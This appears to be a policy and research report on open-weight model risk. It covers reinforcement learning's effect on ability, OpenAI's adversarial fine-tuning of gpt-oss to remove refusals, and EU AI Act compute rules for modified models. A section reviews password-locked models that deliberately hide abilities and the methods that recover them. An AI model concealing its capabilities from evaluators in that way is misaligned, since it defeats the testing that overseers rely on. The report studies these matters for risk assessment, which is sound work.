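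The leak is hard to deny, but it may not be the whole explanation. Random rewards favor no answer on average, so something else must steer the training. Shao and colleagues pointed to GRPO's clipping. With a limit of 20%, the update stops pushing up the probability of a token that started at 2% once it passes 2.4%, while a token at 90% can never reach its limit of 108%. Common patterns can therefore grow at the expense of rare ones, and one of Qwen's common patterns, reasoning in the style of computer code, happens to work well in mathematics.

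Later papers disagree about this. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the answers are. Its authors believe their training data did not overlap with Qwen's, but Qwen may still have seen the test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and gave the model strings of random tokens in place of problems. The model's response to random-reward training depended on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Training may simply have made the model more inclined to do mathematics when asked.

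These findings weaken some of the evidence that models can be improved with little compute. For example, Grail's large gain with outside contributors came from a Qwen 2.5 model tested on MATH, the collection that MATH-500 is drawn from. Nobody has shown that memorized problems caused that gain, but it needs to be confirmed on newer problems. DeepSeek's results for R1-Zero are less likely to reflect memorization, since they include an olympiad held after the model's training data ends.

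### Where the dispute stands

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A language model assigns some probability to every possible answer, so with unlimited attempts any model would eventually solve any problem. An ability can therefore only be new relative to a given number of attempts. If training raises the chance of success from one in a billion to one in ten, the model has in practice gained a new ability.

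For short training runs on mathematics, most of the evidence supports Yue and colleagues' finding that the model mostly becomes more reliable, and often stops solving some problems it used to solve only rarely. Their stronger conclusion, that the starting model limits what training can achieve, has not held up as well. ProRL's puzzle results and the results on reasoning quality are modest exceptions to it.

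In 2026, researchers have increasingly treated the loss of variety as a problem to fix. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tests a method that keeps the model close to its starting version on selected problems. This protects existing successes but does not add new kinds of solution. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, show how to train for pass@k directly. Their method multiplies the reward for a correct answer by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the success rate that the ideal trained model would have on the problem. With k = 4, the multiplier is 2.9 for a problem with a 10% success rate and 0.004 for one with a 90% rate, so training concentrates on hard problems. If such methods become standard, the losses that Yue and colleagues measured may be weak evidence about future runs.

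The largest gap in these experiments is that they don't test agent tasks. They all grade a single response, whereas an agent acts, sees the result and acts again. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that training on such tasks might produce abilities beyond the starting model, because the environment supplies experience that the model could not generate alone. Miahi's run on Macs is weak evidence against this, since much of the improvement probably came from using a search tool more often.

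### Reliability and risk

Training that only makes a model more reliable can still add significant danger on tasks with many steps. If a task has ten steps and a model has a 50% chance of completing each one, it finishes the whole task 0.1% of the time. At 95% per step, it finishes 60% of the time. A pass@k experiment on the separate steps would barely show this change, because even the weaker model has a 99.9% chance of solving a given step at least once in ten attempts.

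This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the model cannot correct a mistake. If the weaker model can tell whether each step worked and has up to five attempts at each, it completes each step 97% of the time and the whole task 73% of the time. If it can tell only at the end whether the task succeeded, it needs about 1,000 complete attempts on average for one success. Reliability therefore matters most when the model cannot detect errors until late in the task.

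The same applies to someone who asks a model a single hard question. If 1% of answers are correct, 256 attempts will contain two or three good ones among more than 250 bad ones. A user who can't tell them apart and picks one at random is still right only 1% of the time, although pass@256 is 92%. Taking the most common answer helps only if the correct one appears more often than any particular wrong one. Zhang and colleagues' results on the 120 AIME problems show how much the ability to check is worth:

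| | One answer | Most common of 16 answers | Any of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.0% | 16.7% | 30.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 19.3% | 25.8% | 40.0% |

A user with an answer-checker can get 30% from the starting model. Without a checker, the best option here gives 16.7%, which is less than the trained model gets with a single answer.

How easily a user can check answers depends on the task. Someone looking for a flaw in a program can run each proposed attack on a private copy and discard the failures, so a model with a high pass@k already gives that person a usable ability. Someone following instructions to make a pathogen might need weeks of laboratory work and scarce materials to test each version. Ord's concern about a user who needs only a few very good answers applies fully only if the user can tell which answers are good.

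In reinforcement learning, the coordinator uses a checker during training, on problems with known answers or software tests, and the trained model is right more often on the first attempt. If this improvement carries over to problems that are harder to check, anyone who downloads the new weights benefits from it, even if they can't check the answers themselves.

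## OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss: can a test before release bound later risk?

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can train the model for dangerous tasks, as a later attacker would. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two gpt-oss open-weight reasoning models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which contributed to the company's decision to release the weights. Other developers had mostly reported how often their released models refused harmful requests, which reveals little about a model that anyone can retrain.

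### The training and the comparison models

Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled attacker who had good reinforcement learning software, could collect specialist data, and could spend millions of dollars on compute, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 million to $10 million would buy 500,000 to 5 million chip-hours. DeepSeek used 147,000 for R1 and R1-Zero combined. Wallace and colleagues do not report how much compute OpenAI's own test runs used, so those runs may not have matched the imagined attacker's budget.

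The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general abilities. They then used more reinforcement learning to train specialist versions for biology and cybersecurity. They trained the biology version to answer questions with a web browser, using public, internal and synthetic data. They trained the cybersecurity version on 264 "capture the flag" puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string.

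OpenAI compared the results with those of o3, then one of its strongest closed models. In biology, it also compared them with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. To judge absolute risk, it used the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High in both fields.

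| Tests | Trained gpt-oss against o3 | Trained gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point ahead on one, behind on three | Generally ahead, often by little |
| Biology tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points ahead of R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Behind | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both at 0% without hints | Not compared |

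In biology, the training helped considerably, mostly because the model stopped refusing and made better use of the browser. The model still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, the gain was within the margin of error. The model had never refused those tasks, and browsing rarely helped with them. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as mismanaging its time, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches too early.

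Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available, but would not substantially advance the frontier. Their comparison with other open models is cautious because those models received no extra training. With the same extra training as gpt-oss, they would probably have come closer to it or overtaken it.

The comparison with OpenAI's High risk threshold is less reassuring because o3 was already close to it, according to METR (2025), which evaluates AI models and reviewed the experiment's methods. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI was already treating the newer ChatGPT Agent as High. A model that matches o3 after training may therefore need only a modest improvement to reach High.

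### From a test score to a ceiling

An experiment like this shows that someone can raise a model's abilities at least as far as the tester did. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the Chinese organizations Concordia AI and Z.ai, describe such simulated attacks as giving "tighter upper bounds" on a model's worst behavior than ordinary tests. But the score is an upper bound on later risk only if four assumptions hold:

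1. The tester's training is at least as strong as that of any later actor.
2. The tests cover the dangerous tasks.
3. Methods, tools and data will not improve much after the test.
4. Abilities gained elsewhere, through harmless training or from other models, will not carry over to the dangerous tasks.

Wallace and colleagues did not claim to have proved all these assumptions, and they list several ways in which they may have underestimated the model. A developer that relies on such a test when it publishes weights is also implicitly relying on the assumptions, and it cannot take the weights back if an assumption turns out to be wrong.

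### Whether later actors could train harder

OpenAI had advantages as a tester that few outsiders could match in 2025. It trained gpt-oss with the same software as its own reasoning models, and it had o3 to help produce training data.

Training on machines lent by contributors would not obviously exceed the assumed budget either. The roughly 160 chips used to pretrain Covenant-72B over the internet would supply 1.4 million chip-hours if they ran for a full year, worth $2.8 million at $2 an hour. The final run for the larger Thomson model cost under $450,000.

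However, Thomson Reuters also put its starting model through extensive mid-training on additional text before reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's testers did not do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that additional pretraining might have improved gpt-oss further, especially in biology. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material out of the pretraining data and roughly halved several other biology datasets.

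To check the effect of the halving, OpenAI gave the same training against refusals to o4-mini, a closed model whose biology data had not been halved. It did about as well on biology as gpt-oss, so an attacker would probably gain little by restoring the ordinary biology texts. The result is weaker evidence about the effect of restoring the hazardous documents, because the paper doesn't say whether OpenAI had also filtered them out of o4-mini's data. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge can survive filtering in specialized biology models and that common techniques can recover it.

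A later actor also does not have to be malicious. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI's threat model excluded actors with more resources than its imagined attacker, so the experiment did not address this case. According to Tse and colleagues, ordinary users can download a version that a professional team has already modified instead of making difficult modifications themselves. The tester therefore has to match the best-resourced group that will publish its weights, which may have far more resources than a typical attacker.

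### How well training uncovers hidden abilities

Even a well-funded tester might fail to elicit an ability the model already has. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden performance by fine-tuning, without using the password.

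On tasks with long answers, such as programming, a single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the lost performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. When the demonstrations were often wrong, performance stayed below the model's true level however many the researchers used. Reinforcement learning could still recover most of the ability if the model's early attempts were good enough and the researchers could recognize the successful ones.

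These results support OpenAI's choice to train the model instead of only prompting it. But password-locked models may be unusually easy to unlock. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that when hidden knowledge is this easy to extract from a test model, success is better evidence of the model's weakness than of the method's strength. It describes newer test models that better resist both prompting and further training.

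Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable where humans cannot provide good demonstrations, for example because the model's hidden abilities exceed theirs. Their method does not estimate the gains from tools, from software that organizes a model's work as an agent, or from very large training runs that teach new abilities. These are what a later developer is most likely to add. A tester who finds nothing by fine-tuning can therefore be fairly confident that the model has no simple dormant ability, but much less confident about what years of outside development could produce.

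### Dangerous tasks outside the tests

OpenAI tested two of the three kinds of danger its framework tracked. It did no specialist training for the third, a model's ability to speed up AI research, because it thought gpt-oss was far from the framework's High level and a little extra training was unlikely to bring it much closer.

Most of the biology tests used harmless questions to test the model on steps that might hold an attacker back. The questions were in writing, so the results do not show how well a person would do in a laboratory with the model's help. The cybersecurity training data included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and Wallace and colleagues call their datasets relatively small.

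METR's review did more to strengthen the training than to widen the range of tasks. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. By METR's count, OpenAI implemented five of its seven recommendations on drawing out capabilities, but only two of its six on additional tests. The resulting improvements included extra training on errors in biology protocols and a corrected version of one test.

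The zero scores on simulated networks are also hard to interpret as a bound. They show that neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete these attacks unaided, but if only complete attacks earned credit, the scores don't show how close the models came. In the ten-step example above, a model that got each step right half the time almost never finished the task. A test that gave credit for each step would detect such partial ability much earlier.

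### Improvement after the test

The assumption that methods will stay about the same is the weakest of the four. Heim and Koessler's estimate that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute predates R1, and developers have found better methods since. A model that has already had extensive reinforcement learning, as gpt-oss had, is harder to improve, and INTELLECT-2 barely improved on QwQ-32B. But Thomson also started from a model that Alibaba had already trained to reason, and in 2026 gained 15 points on a test of legal agents.

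Miahi's 2026 run on Macs more than doubled a smaller model's accuracy on biomedical questions, largely by teaching it to search. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss to browse, so the same training would probably improve it less. Neither example measures a dangerous ability or starts from gpt-oss, but both show that outsiders can still make large improvements in a chosen field for much less than the budget OpenAI assumed.

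Better agent software is another likely source of progress. Wallace and colleagues used simple tools. They note that other studies got better results with more elaborate software that tracks progress and delegates parts of a task. Since gpt-oss failed at hacking mainly because of general weaknesses as an agent, such software might help even without retraining.

Their experiment with repeated attempts gives a rough idea of how much room there was. They fitted this curve to the model's pass@k on the professional-level puzzles:

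pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

This is the earlier formula for independent attempts with an added exponent, α, to account for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If α were 0.5, for example, 100 attempts would count as only 10 independent ones. By extrapolating the fitted curve, the team estimated that to solve 75% of the puzzles, the model would need 367 attempts at each.

As they point out, an attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would risk discovery on a live system. The estimate also matters for later training, because reinforcement learning turned many occasional successes into reliable ones in the pass@k experiments on mathematics. If a better training recipe did this for hacking, gpt-oss could greatly exceed its tested score without learning anything fundamentally new.

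Retraining also takes less expertise than it used to. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI agents can increasingly help an attacker with the engineering. The agents have improved quickly. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they had evaluated was clearly below High in cybersecurity. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model had reached Critical, the level above High. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. People who retrain gpt-oss now have much better assistants than the 2025 attacker had, even though gpt-oss is no more capable.

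### Abilities from harmless training and other models

Training in one field often adds little in another. Thomson's legal training slightly lowered the model's scores in coding and mathematics, and INTELLECT-2's training on mathematics and code hardly affected its science score. On this evidence, a company that trains gpt-oss for, say, contract law is unlikely to make it much better at biology by accident.

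Transfer between related skills is more plausible. Wallace and colleagues mention that dangerous capabilities could be a byproduct of training in general science or cybersecurity. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one kind of task could unlock abilities in others, even when those were locked with different passwords. The model already had these abilities, so the experiment doesn't show that new knowledge spreads in the same way. Training gpt-oss on ordinary office or programming tasks could improve its time management and tool use, the skills it lacked in the hacking tests.

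Training on a stronger model's answers can also improve a model's abilities, as when DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers from R1. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on successful hacking examples from a precursor to o3, but its hacking did not improve. A later and stronger teacher model might produce better results. If that teacher were open, an attacker could use it directly, and the release of gpt-oss would add little danger. A closed teacher with good safeguards is more worrying, because someone could collect its answers to harmless technical problems and use them to train an open model that those safeguards don't cover.

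### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers this kind of testing. Companies that sign the Code agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation, which means using technical methods to bring out the full range of what a model can do. The Code's examples include better prompts, tools, more computation per answer, and fine-tuning. At a minimum, testers must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the risk, and match the model's expected use.

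The wording refers to misusers' capabilities, not their resources, and sets no budget. For protection against theft of the weights, the Code describes a standard attacker as about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. For elicitation, however, each company decides which misusers are relevant and what they can do. OpenAI's imagined attacker is a reasonable choice, but another company could choose a much weaker attacker.

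Under the Code, a company deciding whether a risk is acceptable must add a safety margin for later improvements in capability and for the possibility that its tests did not reveal everything the model can do. It must also update its report to the EU's AI Office if the model's capabilities change materially, for example through "further post-training". The Code doesn't specify whether post-training by outsiders counts, but the phrase is broad enough to include it.

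Regular updates are due every six months, but only for a company's most capable models on the market, with some exceptions. gpt-oss did worse than o3 on most tests, so this requirement might never have covered it. An open model can therefore fall outside the requirement when its developer releases something better, even though outsiders can still download and improve it.

Signing the Code is voluntary. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, companies have a strong incentive to sign because regulators will presume that those following the Code comply with the AI Act, although the Code says that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A larger gap is that the chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. By the estimates above, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3.5 are both well below the Act's compute threshold for such risk, so neither would need this testing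 on compute alone, even though both have served as starting points for large improvements.

### Whether anyone repeated the test in 2026

No developer appears to have published a comparable test of its own open-weight model in 2026. Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". They also recommend lower risk thresholds for open models than for closed ones, because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw the weights after release.

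Z.ai helped write that guidance in November 2026, and the guide presents Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example of a careful release. Selected security partners evaluated the model first. Z.ai then gave wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The guide does not report any test in which Z.ai or its partners trained GLM-5.3 for dangerous tasks. Some developers may have run such tests in private. As the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point pointed out in 2026, developers measure safety against standards they set themselves and have no obligation to publish the results.

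### How long a result stays useful

The gpt-oss experiment supports only the claim that, in mid-2025, OpenAI's best attempts did not raise the model's performance much above o3's on a particular set of biology and hacking tests. For such a claim to be useful later, a developer has to state the budget, the date and the tasks, and allow for change in each.

For changes over time, the developer can calculate roughly when the safety margin will run out. Suppose T is the score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, S is the best score after worst-case training, u is an allowance for weaknesses in the test, and g is the expected yearly gain from better methods. The result then holds for about

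(T − S − u) / g years.

With invented values of 80 for T, 62 for S, 6 for u and 12 points a year for g, the margin lasts one year. To make it last two, the developer would have to release only models that scored 50 or less. The yearly gain is the hardest number to estimate, and a sudden advance like the first reasoning models could eliminate the margin.

Outsiders can't do this calculation for gpt-oss because OpenAI has not published the scores that would count as High. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not disclose them.

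To estimate the effect of larger budgets, a developer could train at several levels of compute and extrapolate from the results. Such forecasts have been reliable only up to about twice the compute already used, even in mathematics, so a $1 million test might support a cautious estimate for $2 million, but not for $10 million. Other kinds of tasks need their own tests, since a curve fitted to results on hacking puzzles does not predict performance on laboratory work.

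Tse and colleagues recommend testing again whenever the training data, post-training methods, tools or form of release change materially. A developer could also retrain its published models each year with the latest methods. If an old model proved dangerous, the developer could warn hosting platforms and those who would have to defend against misuse, and hold back its next release. It should compare each new model with a fixed danger level as well as with existing open models. Otherwise, as Wallace and colleagues warn, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each seemed only slightly riskier than the last.

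Repeated tests are most valuable before a model's weights are public, when the developer can still decide not to publish them. A developer that first offers a model only through its own service, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, can spend several months trying new training methods and agent software on it before making that decision.

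## The EU AI Act: the one-third rule for modified models

The EU's AI Act requires safety testing only from providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. When an outsider retrains a released model, someone has to test the result only if it belongs to that class and the law treats someone as its provider. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap with a rule based on training compute. Chen and colleagues took their hardware formula for Thomson from the same document. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission follows them in its enforcement.

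### The two thresholds

The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. It chose this figure because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. The figure is only an indication. A model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold can be.

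The Commission had first proposed 10²², according to *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird. Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above even the higher figure and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source license needs only the copyright policy and the data summary.

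The Act itself sets the second threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP. It presumes that a model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, even if the model is open-source. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Because developers plan their compute in advance, the notification can be due before training begins.

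DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen3.5 all fall between the two thresholds, at an estimated 3×10²⁴ to 4×10²⁴ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8×10²⁵, is above both.

### When an outsider becomes a provider

A downstream modifier is someone who changes a model without being its original provider or acting on that provider's behalf. In principle, the Commission regards a modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. To give modifiers something they can calculate, it adds an indicator:

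M > C₀ / 3

M is the training compute of the modification, and C₀ is that of the original model.

The Commission made the limit relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training on 100 billion tokens takes 6×10²⁰ FLOP for a model with 1 billion parameters and 6×10²² FLOP for one with 100 billion. A fixed limit could therefore cover a modification of the large model but not an equally thorough modification of the small one.

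Above the one-third threshold, the Commission expects a model to have changed enough that regulators and companies building on it need new documentation. It also expects the modifier to have used enough new data to justify a copyright policy and a data summary. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission thinks its provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change that risk.

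These are good reasons to regulate people who modify a model heavily, but they do not show that smaller modifications are unimportant. The guidelines also give no evidence for choosing a third over, say, a tenth. The comparison by data fits training on existing text better than reinforcement learning, where the result depends heavily on the checker and the training recipe. R1-Zero's large gain on AIME came from reinforcement learning that probably took about 0.6% of V3's pretraining compute, less than a fiftieth of the amount at which an outsider modifying V3 would become a provider.

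The European Commission could still treat such an outsider as a provider, because the one-third figure is only an indicator and the underlying principle mentions capabilities. But the Commission says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third, and a modifier who stayed below that could reasonably rely on this answer. The Commission accepts that few modifications may reach a third today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

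A modifier who passes the one-third threshold becomes a new provider, with duties that depend on whether the starting model has systemic risk. If it doesn't, the modifier's documentation, copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the modification, and safety testing is required only if the modified model itself has systemic risk. If the starting model does have systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the safety duties.

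For those models, however, a third is a large amount of compute. For Llama 3.1 405B it is 1.3×10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the threshold above which a new model is presumed to pose systemic risk. An outsider could use enough compute to reach that threshold while modifying Llama and still not become a provider by this measure. Nvidia's reinforcement learning for Llama-Nemotron Ultra took an estimated 1.5×10²³ FLOP, about 1% of the one-third limit.

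### If the original compute is unknown

Some developers do not publish how much compute they used. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed limit. The limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (3.3×10²⁴) for a starting model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP (3.3×10²²) for any other general-purpose model.

The fallback limit is set as if the starting model had only just qualified as general-purpose. The 32.5-billion-parameter model in the example run took 3.5×10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain, so a third is 1.2×10²⁴ FLOP, which is 35 times the fallback limit. If the releaser does not disclose its token count, the fallback limit applies, and someone who modifies the model can become a provider after using far less compute.

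The next table applies both limits to several runs. The last column shows the result if the modifier could not estimate the original compute.

| Run | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the one-third limit | Share of the fallback limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500-step example | 5.3×10²¹ | 0.5% | 16% |
| INTELLECT-2, middle estimate | 1.1×10²² | 0.9% | 33% |
| R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, if done by an outsider | 2.0×10²² | 1.8% | 60% |
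| Thomson-1.0-Large, published total | 4.6×10²³ | 38% | 1,400% |

The example run would have to be about 220 times larger to exceed a third of its starting model's training compute, but only about 6 times larger to exceed the fallback limit.

For Thomson the choice of limit matters because the 38% depends on an assumed token count for Qwen3.5. A modifier may use any estimation method within the Commission's 30% margin of error if it documents its assumptions, but it is unclear whether a token count borrowed from an older model qualifies. If it doesn't, Thomson Reuters is 14 times over the fallback limit. Even the lower estimate of about 4×10²² FLOP, which assumes more realistic chip utilization, is slightly over.

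### Whether rollouts count

The annex to the guidelines defines "training compute" in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it is only the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model has systemic risk, it is cumulative and includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, such as compute used to generate private synthetic data.

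Private rollouts clearly belong in the cumulative total, since they are text that a model generates for training, but whether they fall under the narrower meaning is uncertain. The case for including them is that a reinforcement learning update can't happen without rollouts. In some systems, including Thomson's, the update formula also uses the probabilities recorded during generation.

However, generating a rollout does not change any parameters. The trainer calculates the update later, in a separate forward and backward pass over the finished text. The Commission also mentions synthetic data separately when it explains the cumulative total. If producing training text already contributed "directly" to the updates, the narrower meaning would exclude very little. Excluding rollouts therefore seems the slightly better reading, especially for discarded ones, which the trainer never uses.

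Suppose the example run discarded nine of every ten rollouts and still trained on 20.5 billion tokens. For each of those tokens, the update takes 6 operations per parameter, and generating ten rollouts for every one kept takes 10 × 2 = 20. Counting generation as well as the update gives 26 operations per parameter instead of 6, or about 4.3 times as much.

| What counts | Total FLOP | Growth needed to pass a third of the original | Growth needed to pass the fallback |
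|---|---|---|---|
| Updates only | 4.0×10²¹ | 290 times | 8.3 times |
| Updates and the rollouts used | 5.3×10²¹ | 220 times | 6.3 times |
| Updates and all rollouts, with 90% discarded | 1.7×10²² | 68 times | 1.9 times |

Under all of these readings, the run uses well under a third of the original compute. Under the fallback limit, a run twice as large would make its coordinator a provider if all rollouts counted, but would reach only a quarter of the limit if none did. Contributors to distributed training mainly generate rollouts, so excluding rollouts would leave out nearly all the compute they supply.

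### A model above 10²⁵ FLOP that nobody has to report

Suppose a company releases a model that took 9×10²⁴ FLOP to train, and an unconnected group adds 2×10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning. The new model's total is 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP, because the Commission also counts the compute used to produce the original weights. The law therefore presumes that the new model has systemic risk.

The duty to notify the Commission falls on a model's provider. By the Commission's indicator, the modified model has no provider, because the group used less than 3×10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the compute used to train the original. The company must keep track of its own compute for as long as the model is in use, but the Commission does not treat an outsider's training as part of the same model's lifecycle. The company would have had to notify the Commission if it had done the extra training itself or hired the group to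 do it.

The group arguably must notify anyway. Under the Commission's principle, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's systemic risk. Crossing 10²⁵ seems to do this, because the law presumes that models above that threshold are risky. The Act also defines a provider broadly, as anyone who develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market under their own name. But the guidelines would give the group good grounds for thinking it did not have to notify, and the Commission might find it hard to justify a large fine.

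The gap is fairly narrow. An outside modifier can cross 10²⁵ FLOP without adding more than a third of the original compute only if the starting model's compute, C₀, was more than 7.5×10²⁴ FLOP, because C₀ + C₀/3 must exceed 10²⁵. With a smaller starting model, any modifier who added enough compute to cross the threshold would also exceed a third, become a provider and have to notify. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3.5 are both well below 7.5×10²⁴ FLOP.

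The two meanings of training compute could widen the gap. If rollouts count toward the cumulative total but not toward the one-third threshold, and the modifier discards nine in ten rollouts, 4.3 operations count toward the total for every one that counts toward the threshold. The starting model would then need only about 4.1×10²⁴ FLOP.

Successive modifiers could also cross the threshold together. If four groups in turn each added just under a third of the compute already used to train the model they received, the total would rise from 3.5×10²⁴ FLOP to about 1.1×10²⁵. The Commission does not explain whether the "original model" in such a chain is the first one or the latest.

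But few outsiders could afford to exploit the gap in one step. At 5% of peak speed, 2×10²⁴ FLOP would take about 11 million chip-hours on H100-class chips, which would cost $22 million at $2 an hour. That is about a hundred times what R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took. The more common problem is cheap training that greatly improves a model without approaching any of these limits.

### Designation by capability

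The Commission can also classify a general-purpose model as having systemic risk without relying on the compute threshold, if it finds that the model matches the most advanced ones in what it can do or in how much impact it has. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include compute, benchmark results and the number of users.

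In principle, this covers a model that someone has improved with very little compute. But the Commission would have to discover the model without a notification, then decide that the modifier counts as a provider, because the duties fall on providers. The duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, and by then people may already have downloaded the weights.

The AI Office has limited resources to do this. Its unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The scientific panel held only its second regular meeting on November 23, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act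 scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission compares it with the most advanced models at the time, and explicitly does not use a fixed level of capability. A retrained open model could become good enough to help with a dangerous task while staying well behind the newest closed models. It would not qualify unless its impact alone justified designation. A model in the notification gap might therefore avoid the safety duties even if somebody reported it. The provider of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP can use the same comparison to argue that its model doesn't belong in the class.

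### Measuring changes in behavior

An alternative to counting compute is to test how much a modified model differs from the original. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, describes two ways to do this.

The method they prefer compares capability profiles. A tester gives both models tasks of known difficulty, estimates each model's level in four broad cognitive areas, and adds up the differences:

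d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + |C₃ − C₃′| + |C₄ − C₄′|

Each C is the original model's level in one area, and each C′ is the modified model's. If training raises one level by 3 points and leaves the others alone, d is 3. If it changes every level by 1 point, d is 4. Taking only the largest difference would instead rank the first change above the second. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because successive changes in the same direction add up, which would be useful for a chain of modifications. Losses count as much as gains, so a modification that damages a model could also make it count as a new one.

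Their second method compares the two models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It uses a measure called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree by chance. A κ of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would. Suppose each question has four options, the original model gets 60% right, the retrained model gets 80% right, and they choose the same option 65% of the time. The expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.8 for right answers plus 0.4 × 0.2 / 3 for identical wrong ones, or about 0.51. κ is then 0.29, so by this measure the model has changed a great deal. The full version uses the probability each model gives every option, so it can also detect when a model has become more confident in answers it already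 preferred.

Pacchiardi and colleagues favor capability profiles because breadth defines a general-purpose model. This is a weakness for dangerous capabilities, because training that made a model much better at one kind of laboratory work might hardly affect four broad cognitive levels. Comparing answers on a benchmark from that field would be more likely to reveal the improvement, and they accept that regulators could adapt their second method this way. The study does not examine which modifications would give a model systemic risk.

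Either method needs a threshold, and Pacchiardi and colleagues leave that choice to policymakers. Because testing takes work, they also consider simpler proxies such as compute, cost and the amount of new data, but would first check whether these predict changes in behavior. An experimenter would apply one training method in varying amounts to several models and measure how much each model's capability profile changed. A compute limit would make sense only if compute predicted those changes well.

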